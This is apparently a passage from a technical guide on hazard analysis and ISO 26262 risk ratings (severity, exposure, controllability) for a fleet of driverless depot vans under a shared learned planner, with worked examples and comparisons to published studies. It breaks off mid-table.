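1. Identify accidents and system-level hazards, and draw the control structure.
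2. Use the control structure to define the item and its boundary.
3. Run HARA on those hazards by adding operating situations, rating the events and setting safety goals.
4. Use the events and situations to identify unsafe control actions, and then look for their causes.
5. Turn the results into safety requirements and a functional safety concept.

Analysts can use STPA to define the item for HARA systematically and to add hazards that do not depend on a malfunction. HARA supplies the ratings that STPA lacks, along with a list of situations to use as contexts for unsafe commands.

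The Continental project identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. The 176 hazards far exceed the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommended a year later. One hazard is essentially that the car lost steering control because it received a wrong torque value, which combines a hazard with one of its causes. The two methods also define "hazard" differently, since ISO 26262 ties the word to malfunctioning behaviour. The depot team should choose one definition at the start and put causes in the loss scenarios, or it will rate the same event many times.

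### From one drone's fault to the swarm

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with faults inside a single drone and works up to the swarm. In its search-and-rescue example, the hazards include the uncontrolled crash of one drone, with a target rate below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and a collision involving several drones, with a target below 10⁻⁹.

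Each drone has a safety monitor on separate hardware. The monitor compares sensor readings with fixed thresholds and rates navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed. The drone broadcasts these three ratings as a "Health Vector". The swarm's planning software then sets a penalty for assigning each task to that drone. For a degraded drone, the penalty is infinite for tasks that demand agility and moderate for hovering as a radio relay, so the other drones take over its search area.

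Giacomossi and colleagues describe the planned response when a drone's motor loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and limits the drone's speed within 100 milliseconds. The drone broadcasts its new status within 200 milliseconds, and its neighbours reallocate the work within 500 milliseconds. These are design figures, and nobody has yet flown the system. A depot van with weak brakes could report its condition in the same way, and the planner could keep it out of lanes where people walk.

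The approach works only when there is a fault to report. If every van is healthy but two of them are blocking a crossing, all the health reports are normal. The drone design handles one group hazard separately, by giving each drone its own altitude corridor when the whole swarm returns to base at once. Vans cannot be separated by altitude, but reserved stopping places that leave the ambulance route clear would serve a similar purpose.

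The researchers also drew a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to its causes. In their tree, two drones on a collision course collide only if both cooperative planning and reactive avoidance fail. Both depend on software on the same mission computer, so one failure could disable much of the protection, although the monitor should then put the drone into a safe state.

Simonsen and Berby, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used a version of STPA for coordination problems to analyze missions with several drones. Observations of those missions had shown degraded communication, unclear roles, and mismatches between what the operators intended and what the drones were doing. A health report might show the degraded communication, but probably not the unclear roles or the mismatches.

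### Weaknesses of STPA and the replies

STPA does not rank its results by importance. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues list the lack of risk analysis as a gap that HARA has to fill. Leveson and Thomas reply that every result traces back to a loss, so a team can rank results by the losses they lead to. This helps separate injuries from late deliveries, but all ten events in the depot table can injure someone, so they would all share the top rank. The Finnish research centre VTT treats prioritisation as an extension to STPA in its guide. Oscarsson and colleagues used the ISO 26262 ratings and still gave nearly everything ASIL D, partly because their vehicle had no backup systems.

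The results also depend on who does the analysis. Oscarsson and colleagues found most of STPA well structured, but they describe the search for causes as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more. They note that other methods have drawn the same criticism.

Thomas designed his four scenario classes partly to answer this complaint. He reports that they make results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, and that in every project so far they have exposed important scenarios that people had overlooked. He concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach. However, finding more scenarios does not show that different analysts would find the same ones. Two teams could test this directly by analysing the same depot separately and comparing their lists.

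### When to stop searching

No check can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories, not to the contexts in which an action is unsafe. A team that never thinks of an ambulance can fill in all four rows and still miss event 7.

Thomas's scheme does give the team a minimum. It combines four kinds of unsafe command with four classes of scenario, which makes 16 cells per command, or 64 for the depot's four main commands (a path, a fleet stop, a release from the stop, and a van's own emergency braking). Each cell should contain a scenario or a written reason for being empty. The team should then go through the five types of interaction at every kind of place on the site map, including crossings, bays, narrow lanes and the gate.

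After that, people who did not take part should try to add to the list. Loaders know where colleagues take short cuts, and an ambulance crew knows how much room it needs. Simulation may also reveal events that nobody imagined, although simulated workers take only the short cuts that somebody has programmed. Odinokov and Yavorskiy suggest generating thousands of warehouse layouts to train a model to recognise the signs of a coming deadlock, but their worked example involves a single robot putting a can on a kindergarten table.

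The depot team can reasonably stop when a full pass with new people finds more causes for events already in the table but no new events, though this decision is provisional. According to the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, later stages of STPA can be expected to reveal further hazards. The team should also reopen the list whenever the operator retrains the planner, changes the lanes or buys a new model of van. After a near miss that matches no row in the table, it should reopen the list and look for other events of the same type before adding that one.

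## Rating severity and exposure

The depot team now has ten hazardous events to rate for severity, exposure and controllability. The team can look up or measure what determines severity and exposure, such as how badly a van injures the people it hits and how often it passes them. But the ISO 26262 committee wrote both scales with single vehicles in mind, so they leave some questions open when 40 vans share one planner.

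### The severity scale

ISO 26262 rates severity from S0 to S3. It links these classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which accident researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). An event gets the highest class whose condition it meets.

| Class | Description | Link to the AIS |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | At most a 10% chance of an injury of AIS 1 or higher |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 1 or higher |
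| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3 or higher |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or higher |

S3 therefore does not mean that death is the likely outcome. A one-in-eight chance of a critical injury is enough.

Severity depends heavily on impact speed. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) treats a 25 mph (40 km/h) impact from a driverless depot vehicle as potentially life-threatening. The vans in the example reach only 25 km/h, and a worker they knock aside would probably survive. But a van can also run over a worker or pin one against a loading bay, and speed matters much less in those cases. Unless the team can rule them out, S3 is the safer rating. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024)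 also assumes that the vehicle runs over the pedestrian when it assigns S3 to a collision on a city street.

### The exposure scale

Exposure runs from E0 to E4, and a team can rate it by time or by frequency.

| Class | Probability | Share of operating time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | None given | None given |
| E1 | Very low | None given | Less than once a year for most drivers |
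| E2 | Low | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High | Over 10% | Almost every drive |

ISO 26262 requires no ASIL for exposure class E0. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. Its example of an E0 event is a tree falling into the gap behind the car in front, which is estimated to happen six times per billion operating hours.

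The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends rating exposure by share of time for faults that take effect immediately, such as headlights going out at night. Frequency suits faults that stay hidden until someone needs the function, such as an airbag that will not fire. At the depot, share of time therefore suits a steering fault, and frequency suits a failed emergency brake.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that switching from one measure to the other can change the score completely. He also asks where "a few times a year" ends and "once a month" begins. If both measures seem defensible, the team should take the higher class and write down why.

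A car's rating from the frequency column can also be too low for a fleet of depot vans, because the column counts events per year and each van works far more hours than a car. Analysts often assume 400 operating hours a year for a passenger car, according to Kugler Maag. A van that runs 20 hours every day works 7,300 a year. Werling and colleagues rate a partly blocked lane, which a car meets about once in 50 operating hours, as E2. At that rate, a car meets one eight times a year, but the van meets one 146 times, which is at least E3.

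### Why a rare fault does not lower exposure

Exposure rates how likely the situation is in which a fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. People often get this wrong, even in published papers. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines exposure as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) objects to some of its own ASIL C ratings, arguing that the car is often on the road but the triggers for the fault are rare.

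This objection is circular because the team uses the rating to decide how rare the fault has to be. If the team lowers exposure because it expects few faults, it assumes a low fault rate that the design still has to achieve.

Werling and colleagues write the relationship out. For a function that has to respond when a situation arises:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of failure × probability of collision × probability of injury

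In the blocked-lane example, the situation arises 0.02 times an hour (the exposure), a car that fails to react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. The target is at most one death in a billion hours from this cause. The permitted probability of failure is therefore 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in two million encounters. For a fault that takes effect immediately, exposure is instead the share of time spent in the situation, and the result is a permitted failure rate per hour.

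The failure figure must apply to that specific situation. A van's camera may miss people mainly where they crowd together, so its average over the whole depot would understate its failures at a busy crossing. When several terms depend on a common factor, Werling and colleagues warn that simply multiplying them can mislead, and recommend cautious estimates or a finer breakdown.

ISO 21448 makes the distinction harder to keep. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard uses ISO 26262's terms but, in one note, describes exposure as the probability of meeting "triggering conditions". Low sun that blinds a camera is a triggering condition, while a worker standing in the lane is the situation that makes the blinded camera dangerous. The depot team should list triggering conditions and situations in separate columns, because low sun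 affects how often the van fails but not what happens to the worker it hits.

### One death and twenty deaths

The definition of severity in ISO 26262 covers harm to "one or more individuals", but the AIS grades one injury at a time and the severity classes don't account for the number of people harmed. An event that kills one loader is therefore rated S3, the same as one that kills twenty. This is a bigger problem for event 10, in which the whole fleet restarts while workers are standing among the vans, than for a car, which seldom endangers many people at once.

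Adding an S4 class would be awkward because, as Salem and colleagues observe, ISO 26262 never states the acceptable risk behind its ASILs. A team therefore has no basis for working out what S4 should require. The "ASIL E" that Nilsson and colleagues proposed for cooperating vehicles has the same problem.

IEC 61508 gives the team more freedom because the acceptable risk is explicit. The example risk graph in part 5 of the standard, a decision tree for choosing a SIL, has separate consequence classes for one death, several deaths and very many deaths. A team can also set a maximum frequency for each outcome. Suppose the operator accepts an accident that kills one worker once in 100,000 years. For the same expected number of deaths, an accident that kills ten could happen once in a million years. An operator who considers ten deaths in one accident worse than ten deaths in separate accidents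 would choose a stricter limit, perhaps once in ten million years. The choice between these limits can't be settled by calculation, so the operator should make it openly.

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes something similar for automated cars, with a frequency limit for each class of consequence. A depot could add a class for events that cause several deaths. If the team uses ISO 26262 for the van, it can at least write the largest plausible number of victims next to every S3 rating, so that whoever analyses the whole site can see which events need a stricter limit.

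### One van or forty

Suppose each van spends 5% of its time at a crossing with people on it. That is E3. If the 40 vans move independently, the probability that none of them is at an occupied crossing is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one van is there is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

That is E4. Three vans are enough to exceed the 10% limit, and even a situation that takes up 0.5% of each van's time (E2) reaches 18% across the fleet. If a team always used the fleet count, nearly every event would be E4 and the rating would no longer separate common situations from rare ones.

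The right count depends on how many vans the fault affects. When one van's steering fails, only that van's position matters, and it is at an occupied crossing 5% of the time. The per-van count is therefore correct here. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) follows the same convention, stating exposure for a typical vehicle.

The number of vans belongs in the failure rate, not the exposure. If each van's steering fails λ times an hour, the depot can expect 40 × λ × 0.05 = 2λ steering failures an hour at occupied crossings. Multiplying the fleet's failure rate by the fleet's exposure would give 40 × λ × 0.87, or about 35λ, which is 17 times too high.

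A fault in the shared planner can reach every van at once. For example, a clock error on the server might make all position reports look current when they are two seconds old. Someone could then get hurt if any van is at an occupied crossing, so the fleet count and E4 are right. But if the planner sends one bad path to one van at random, the per-van count applies even though the fault is in the planner. With a learned planner, the team often cannot tell how far a fault would spread, and in that case I expect few reviewers would accept anything below the fleet count.

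The 87% also assumes that the vans move independently, but a central planner coordinates them. If it moved all 40 together, at least one would be at an occupied crossing only 5% of the time. If it spread them out evenly, two would be at occupied crossings at every moment. The average number of vans at occupied crossings is two in both cases. Moving them together gives the lower exposure rating, but it also puts all 40 next to the workers at once, when a shared fault could hurt the most people.

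Even a correct per-van rating doesn't account for fleet size. Salem and colleagues assume 1,000 automated vans in Berlin that together kill one pedestrian a year at crosswalks, which is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour if each van runs 22 hours a day. At the same hourly rate, the depot's 40 vans would kill someone about once in 27 years. An operator with 400 vans would have a death about every three years, although each van would have the same rating. The site therefore needs its own limit.

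### Exposure that the planner decides

For ordinary cars, teams can look up many exposure ratings in standard tables, such as those of the German car industry association, VDA (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). These tables fit vehicles with fixed routes less well. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, note that encountering railway tracks may be rare for vehicles in general but frequent for a bus whose route crosses them. They found no guidance on this in ISO 26262.

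At the depot, the planner chooses the route and can change it, so the system's decisions affect how often it meets a situation. Warg and colleagues give this as one reason why the standard HARA is not directly suited to automated driving.

Suppose that under the first planner a van spends 0.8% of its time in the narrow lane beside the loaders, which gives an exposure rating of E2. The operator then retrains the planner for faster deliveries, and the new planner uses the lane as a shortcut, raising the share to 4%, or E3. The old rating is now wrong, along with every requirement the team derived from it, even though no part has failed and the vans' brakes pass the same tests as before.

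The operator can measure the change. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure by counting encounters per hour in driving data, and assumes that the data come from the conditions in which the system will operate. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) raises the concern that data from human drivers may not meet this condition, since automated vehicles may behave differently. Logs from the previous planner have the same weakness. The fleet produces 800 van-hours of new data a day, so a common situation shows up quickly after retraining. But a situation that arises once a month takes many months to count, and the team has to rely on simulation in the meantime.

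Measured exposure can also understate the risk from planner faults. If the planner has learned to avoid occupied crossings, the 5% is low partly because of that avoidance. A fault that makes the planner send bad paths might also stop it from avoiding people, and the vans would then be at occupied crossings more often just when they are most dangerous. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes HARA as evaluating the item without its internal safety mechanisms. By the same reasoning, the team should rate planner faults on the exposure that the lanes and the workers' habits would produce if the planner did not avoid occupied crossings.

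The team can keep a rating valid through retraining in two ways. It can rate the situation at the highest exposure the site layout allows, which is simple but may be expensive. Or it can limit the planner from outside, for instance with a fixed rule in each van's controller that restricts how often the van enters the narrow lane. The rating then holds for any planner, but the rule becomes a safety function and needs an integrity level too.

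### Slicing a situation until it looks rare

A team can also lower the exposure rating without changing the depot. Dividing the occupied crossing, at 5%, by wet or dry floor, loaded or empty van, and day or night gives eight situations that average about 0.6% each. If they are roughly equal in size, all eight are E2, although the vans and the crossing are as dangerous as before. This is tempting because, according to Krisper, going from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort.

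It can also happen by accident. Becker and colleagues list ten categories for describing a bus's situation, including speed, weather, lighting and whether passengers are standing. Choosing one option for each, with curvature and gradient counted separately, gives about 31,000 combinations. A team that rated every combination as its own situation would find hardly any above 1%.

ISO 26262 does not allow operational situations to be described at a level of detail that inappropriately lowers the ASIL. But it leaves what counts as inappropriate to judgement, and *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) finds the standard's definition of an operational situation vague for automated driving.

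Some divisions are justified because they affect how likely or how serious an injury is. The 2026 depot study, for example, separates low from high speed and controlled from uncontrolled pedestrian access. Werling and colleagues keep only the conditions that affect the consequences of the hazardous behaviour. For instance, they leave out rain when it makes poor braking more likely but does not change the collision. They also allow an extra condition that lowers exposure when it excludes cases in which no collision would occur. For a depot van, that could mean counting only the time when a worker is close enough for the van to reach them.

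A reviewer can find over-fine slicing with a few sums:

1. Group the rows that have the same hazard, severity and controllability.
2. Add up their shares of operating time, or their yearly frequencies, and rate the total. If the class rises, the team should merge the rows or justify the division.
3. For each condition in a row, ask which rating would change without it. "Wet floor" matters if the van brakes weakly, but not if it does not brake at all.
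4. Check that the situations for each hazard cover the whole working day. A missing 30% may contain the crossing at shift change.

Kugler Maag's rule of thumb is similarly to combine hazardous events that receive the same three ratings. The reviewer should also double-check any share just below a limit, such as 0.9%, because a small measurement error there changes the class.

### Four events from the depot

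The ratings below use the 5% figure and some further assumptions about the site, which a real team would replace with measurements.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Count used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A worker steps into a lane and the van does not brake | S3 | E4 | Frequency, per van |
| 2. A van brakes hard for no reason and its load falls on a worker | S2 | E3 | Share of time, per van |
| 9. A loader lets one van pass and steps out in front of the next | S3 | E4 | Frequency, per van |
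| 10. The fleet restarts while workers are standing among the vans | S3, several victims | E3 | Frequency, whole fleet |

For event 1, frequency is the right measure of exposure because a failed emergency brake stays hidden until a worker steps out. The team assumes that a worker steps in front of each van on most shifts. The 5% figure, which would have given E3, measures how long the van is near people rather than how often it needs to brake for one of them.

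Unrequested braking takes effect immediately, so the exposure rating for event 2 uses the share of time. That share is 5% if the workers within reach of a falling load are those at the crossings. The severity rating of S2 assumes boxes that one person can lift. Full pallets would raise it to S3.

Event 10 gets different exposure ratings by duration and by frequency. Suppose the supervisor stops the fleet for ten minutes twice a month, and workers walk in among the vans each time. The stops take up 20 minutes in 600 operating hours, or under 0.06%, which would be E2. But the failure can occur at every restart, so the team rates the event by frequency, and twice a month is E3. One faulty release moves all 40 vans, so the team counts stops of the whole fleet and records that several people could die.

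The rating for event 9 depends most on the planner. The current planner may seldom send two vans through a narrow lane in quick succession, and the logs might support E3 or even E2. But nothing in the design prevents a retrained planner from doing so every hour, so the team rates the event E4 until a fixed rule outside the planner enforces a minimum gap between vans.

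## Rating controllability when there is no driver

Controllability, the last of the three ISO 26262 ratings, is how well people can avoid the harm. Removing the driver affects it more than it affects severity or exposure. When a car's lane keeping fails, the driver can usually steer back, but a depot van has no one on board to do that. Analysts disagree about who or what should take the driver's place in the rating.

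### What the classes measure

| Class | Description | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone avoids the harm |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% of people avoid the harm |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% avoid it |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% avoid it |

For an event rated S3 and E4, C1 leads to ASIL B, C2 to ASIL C and C3 to ASIL D. An event rated C0 gets no ASIL. C3 is a broad class that includes both a fault that 85% of people would escape and one that nobody could.

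ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the timely reactions of "the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures". NHTSA and FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, both quote this wording. They explain that these persons can include passengers and people near the vehicle, and Kugler Maag gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. Some papers define controllability more narrowly, by the driver alone. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition as referring to "the timely reactions of the driver", and Schildbach describes controllability as the ability of an average driver.

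The controllability rating still applies to a van with nobody in it, because a loader's ability to get out of the way counts. But Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, points out that drivers also notice faults. A driver would probably smell overheating brakes, whereas a driverless van needs a sensor to detect them.

### Rating everything C3

The simplest policy is to assume that nobody can intervene. NHTSA did this in a study of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for automation Levels 4 and 5, at which the system needs no driver to take over. Some of these cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and no law requires a second system to handle a lane-centring failure. The analysts therefore chose C3 for both levels.

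In their results, four of the five hazards came out at ASIL B with an attentive driver, and one, excessive steering, came out at ASIL D. At Levels 4 and 5, all five came out at ASIL D. The same thing happens across the whole rating scheme. Of the 12 combinations of severity class (S1 to S3) and exposure class (E1 to E4), nine need only QM at C1, but only three do at C3.

Mohan notes that a component designed for a car with a driver may inherit a higher ASIL in an automated one, so engineers have to analyse it again before they can reuse it.

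If every event is rated C3, the controllability rating also no longer distinguishes between events. Suppose one fault makes a van creep forward at walking pace and another makes it enter a crossing at full speed. If both could kill someone and both situations are common, both get ASIL D, although most people could step away from the creeping van. Designers also have less reason to make vans slower or easier to see, because giving people more time to react no longer lowers the ASIL.

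Still, C3 is practical for the depot because it requires no data on how workers react and remains valid after the operator retrains the planner. I'd use it as the default and ask for evidence before accepting a lower rating.

### Crediting the people nearby

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* describes a case where bystanders lowered the rating. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues analysed a driverless truck that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. Because nobody is aboard the truck, they assumed that controllability depends on the surrounding road users. They rated the goal of detecting obstacles and stopping for them QM, because the truck travels at no more than 12 km/h and people can generally cope with it at that speed.

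The depot vans reach 25 km/h, so a worker ten metres ahead of one has 1.4 seconds to move, compared with three seconds for the truck. Many loaders also have their backs to the traffic or their arms full, and a person standing against a loading bay has nowhere to go. Stolte and colleagues based their controllability ratings entirely on expert judgement, so another team cannot reuse their QM classification as a measured result.

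Workers may also become worse at avoiding vans as the vans become more reliable. After a year in which every van has stopped at the crossing, few people will check whether the next one is slowing down. A team that measures reactions in the first week could therefore overestimate how many workers will avoid a van when a fault occurs later.

The operator can help workers react by adding equipment outside the vans, such as a separate camera at the crossing that triggers a horn when a van approaches too fast. The horn counts as one of the definition's "external measures" if it lies outside the item. If the team has defined the whole depot as one item, the horn is part of it, and the team should treat it as a safety measure with its own requirements.

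### One supervisor and 40 alarms

The remote supervisor can stop the fleet, and the definition of controllability does not exclude someone at a distance, so she could take the driver's place in the rating. To do so, she needs to notice the problem, understand it and act before the van reaches anyone.

NHTSA's study cites research in which distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and other research in which their attention took about ten seconds to return to the road. A van at full speed covers about five metres in 0.7 seconds and 69 metres in ten. The analysts concluded that having a driver in the seat was not enough. When they assumed an inattentive driver in a partly automated car, they rated all five hazards ASIL D, as they did with no driver.

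*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* lists latency, reduced situation awareness and lost connections as new problems when an operator drives a vehicle over a mobile network. At the depot, a radio failure could block new paths and the supervisor's stop command at once. Each van would then need to stop by itself, so the controllability rating would give the supervisor no credit for the stop.

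Simultaneous alarms are harder for a supervisor to handle than a single one. Suppose a clock error on the server disturbs every position report, and all 40 vans raise an alarm at once. If the supervisor needs five seconds to assess each alarm and harm could follow within ten seconds, she can deal with only two vans in time. That is 5% of the vans, and C2 requires at least 90%. A person who approves the actions of many software agents can have the same problem.

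The supervisor could avoid the queue by stopping the whole fleet at the first alarm, but false alarms would stop it too. If each van raised one false alarm a day and each fleet stop lasted ten minutes, the depot would lose six hours and 40 minutes of its 20-hour day. The supervisor would soon start checking each alarm before pressing the button, which would use up seconds she needs. Each fleet stop also creates a risk that vans will block an ambulance or restart among workers.

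The supervisor also shares control with the planner. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) reports that a workshop with practitioners identified a need to re-examine controllability when a human and a machine share control. In an ordinary car, controllability is fairly clear because the driver can overpower the lane-centring motor. The depot supervisor has the same authority only once the design has dealt with event 6, in which the planner's next path cancels her stop.

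Analysts can count supervision toward controllability when events develop slowly. If stationary vans block an ambulance route, the supervisor and the workers may have several minutes to clear it. The operator can test whether they can clear it in time by running drills at busy times, some with the radio link down.

### Replacing the driver with measured fallback

Another approach is to rate how well the vehicle handles a hazard without human help. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) redefines controllability as the ability of a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, to avoid a hazardous event or reduce its consequences. Shinde and colleagues offer a more detailed, two-part version. Most of them work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics or for safety consultancies.

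**Transferability** is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving function to a fallback and reach a low-risk state within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), without creating new hazards. The FTTI is the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. **Predictability** is how well the people around the vehicle can anticipate what it will do before they have to commit to a response.

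| Number | Transferability (T) | Predictability (P) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full backup takes over without interruption and consistently in time | All measures stay within calibrated limits | 0 |
| 1 | Reliable fallback with reduced performance, usually in time | Occasional deviations that have an explanation | 0 |
| 2 | Fallback works only under some conditions, perhaps ending with a stop in the lane | A measure fails in identifiable conditions or for some observers | 1 |
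| 3 | No fallback, or one that is often too late or unsafe | A measure fails systematically, or several fail together | 2 |

The two classes combine into a controllability class:

C = min(3, T + penalty)

For example, a van might have a reliable but reduced fallback (T1) and movements that confuse people at busy crossings (P2). The penalty for P2 is 1, so T + penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, and the van gets C2. With T2 and P3, the sum would be 4, but the rule caps it at 3.

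#### Where the two classes come from

To assign a transferability class, teams need test results for a stated type of fault, set of operating conditions, scene and fallback manoeuvre. Shinde and colleagues ask teams to record how long detection took, when the fallback started, when the vehicle reached its low-risk state, where it stopped and how often the manoeuvre succeeded. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few successful trials are not enough for a good rating.

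If every trial succeeds, 29 trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that the fallback works at least 90% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works at least 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. Either result holds only for the conditions tested, so 299 successes in an empty, dry lane are little evidence that the fallback works at a wet crossing full of people.

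To rate predictability, a team checks whether the vehicle's movement is usual for the situation, whether its intention is clear, whether its signals agree with its movement, and whether it brakes or swerves sharply for no visible reason. The worst of the four results sets the class.

To score clarity of intention, the team estimates how likely an observer would think each possible manoeuvre is:

clarity = 1 − H ÷ log(number of possible manoeuvres)

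H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the observer is. Suppose a worker thinks an approaching van will either stop or carry on. If the two seem equally likely, the clarity is 0. If the worker is 90% sure it will stop, the clarity is about 0.53, and complete certainty gives 1.

People also need to be certain of the van's intention early enough to respond. If a worker must decide three seconds from now whether to cross and needs one second to respond, the van's intention must be clear within two seconds. Shinde and colleagues accept abrupt braking if people can see the reason for it, and they don't require vehicles to imitate human drivers.

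#### Designed and achievable fallback

A fallback can look better on a drawing than it is on site. Shinde and colleagues therefore subtract the designed class from the class that testing supports:

gap = achievable T − designed T

Lower ratings are better on this scale, so a positive gap means the evidence falls short of the claim. For example, a van's designers may claim T1 because the van can pull into a stopping place when its main computer fails. The narrow lane beside the loaders has no stopping place, so the van can only stop where it is. This supports only T2, so the gap is 1. The team must then qualify the claim, test further or exclude the lane from the operating conditions. If the van also stopped too late on a wet floor, its rating there would be T3, and the gap of 2 would invalidate the claim unless the design or the operating conditions changed.

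This is probably the part of the proposal most useful to a depot. The team has to tie a claim about fallback to a particular place, and the site map shows where the claim is likely to fail.

#### How far to trust the combined number

Shinde and colleagues describe the formula as an illustrative convention, not one derived from accident data. They also offer an alternative rule, which takes the worse of T and P, and a table that experts fill in for each kind of scenario. The alternative rule gives a different rating from the formula in four of the 16 combinations. For T0 and P3, the formula gives C2 and the alternative gives C3. For T2 and P2, the formula gives C3 and the alternative gives C2. In an S3 and E4 situation, each of the four differences changes the ASIL or determines whether one is assigned.

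Shinde and colleagues state that their result "does not replace the ISO 26262 Controllability classification" and does not change how a team determines the ASIL. They add that good fallback or predictability should not relax an ASIL. Yet they also want the result to inform the choice of C class, and they note that a low C class goes with a lower ASIL in the standard's table. It is hard to see how the result could inform that choice without sometimes lowering the ASIL.

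A van with T0 and P0 gets C0, which in ISO 26262 means no ASIL. An excellent backup system would then remove the requirement that was the reason for building it. A depot team can use the tests and the gap as evidence, but it should keep its official C rating separate.

### Counting one brake twice

A team double-counts a safeguard when it uses the safeguard to lower a rating and then to meet the requirement that follows from that rating. Suppose a planner fault sends a van towards a worker. The team reasons that emergency braking will nearly always stop the van, so it chooses C1 instead of C3, and the ASIL falls from D to B. It then names the same emergency braking as the measure that meets the ASIL B goal.

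Some invented figures show the size of the error. If the planner sends such a path once in 1,000 hours and the braking fails one time in 100, a van hits someone about once in 100,000 hours. Counting the braking twice gives once in ten million hours. The depot runs for 7,300 hours a year, so a van would hit someone about every 14 years, but the calculated interval would be about 1,400 years. ISO 26262 does not calculate ASILs this way, but the same mistake makes them too low.

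Shinde and colleagues prohibit double counting, which their scheme would otherwise make likely. They make an exception where the fallback's availability is part of the item definition and the team can justify it under the assumptions of the hazardous event. This exception needs care, since a team could write almost any safeguard into the item definition. The ENSEMBLE analysts' assumption that emergency braking would always work depends on the requirements that someone else has placed on that braking.

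Stolte and colleagues give an example of counting a safety measure's benefit only once. Their first analysis gave ASIL D to the goal of staying within the hard-shoulder markings, so the sensors, control software and actuators all had to meet a high integrity level. They then added a limit on the steering angle, so that a faulty truck would drift into the motorway lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. This lowered the lane-marking goal to ASIL B, but the steering limit now had to meet ASIL D. Engineers have a much better chance of meeting that requirement in a simple device than in a complicated perception system.

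### Can another learning agent count as a controller?

Another van cannot be a controller under the definition because it isn't a person. It might still qualify as an external measure if the item is a single van. For instance, a van that detects another approaching too fast could sound its horn and give a worker time to step back.

The second van should count toward the controllability rating only if it responds well when the first is faulty. Its training may have included very few faulty vans, so a good record in normal traffic is poor evidence that it will. If both vans use the same neural network, they may also fail to detect the same worker. And if the operator retrains the second van, the success rate measured before retraining no longer applies.

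Shinde and colleagues allow developers to reward a learned planner for predictable movement, but warn that the reward is not independent evidence of predictability. A van's planner could learn to signal its intention early because that raises its score, and then be unable to abandon the manoeuvre when a worker steps out. They want a separate monitor to assess what the vehicle does.

Most of these objections might not apply to a frozen, separately developed agent that the team has tested against realistic faults. Even then, the team should rate the event as if the agent were absent and give the agent its own safety requirement. That requirement states how dependable the agent must be, which a lower C class would leave implicit.

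### The depot's planner fault at an occupied crossing

Suppose a fault makes the planner send a van straight over a crossing where a worker is standing. The van would normally start braking 12 metres before the stop line, which is four metres short of the worker. Instead, it continues at 25 km/h and reaches the worker 2.3 seconds after it should have started braking.

The supervisor is unlikely to help. The planner treats its bad path as a good one, so no alarm sounds, and she would have to notice that one van among 40 had failed to slow down. A worker who is watching might step back in time, but one who is used to vans stopping may not realise until this van passes the line, which leaves less than 0.6 seconds. The team cannot defend a C2 rating because it has no evidence that nine out of ten workers would escape.

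Emergency braking may well stop the van, but the team needs it later as a measure for meeting the safety goal, so they rate controllability as C3 without counting it.

The same reasoning gives C3 for the four events that already have severity and exposure ratings:

| Event | Time for a person to react | Rating |
|---|---|---|
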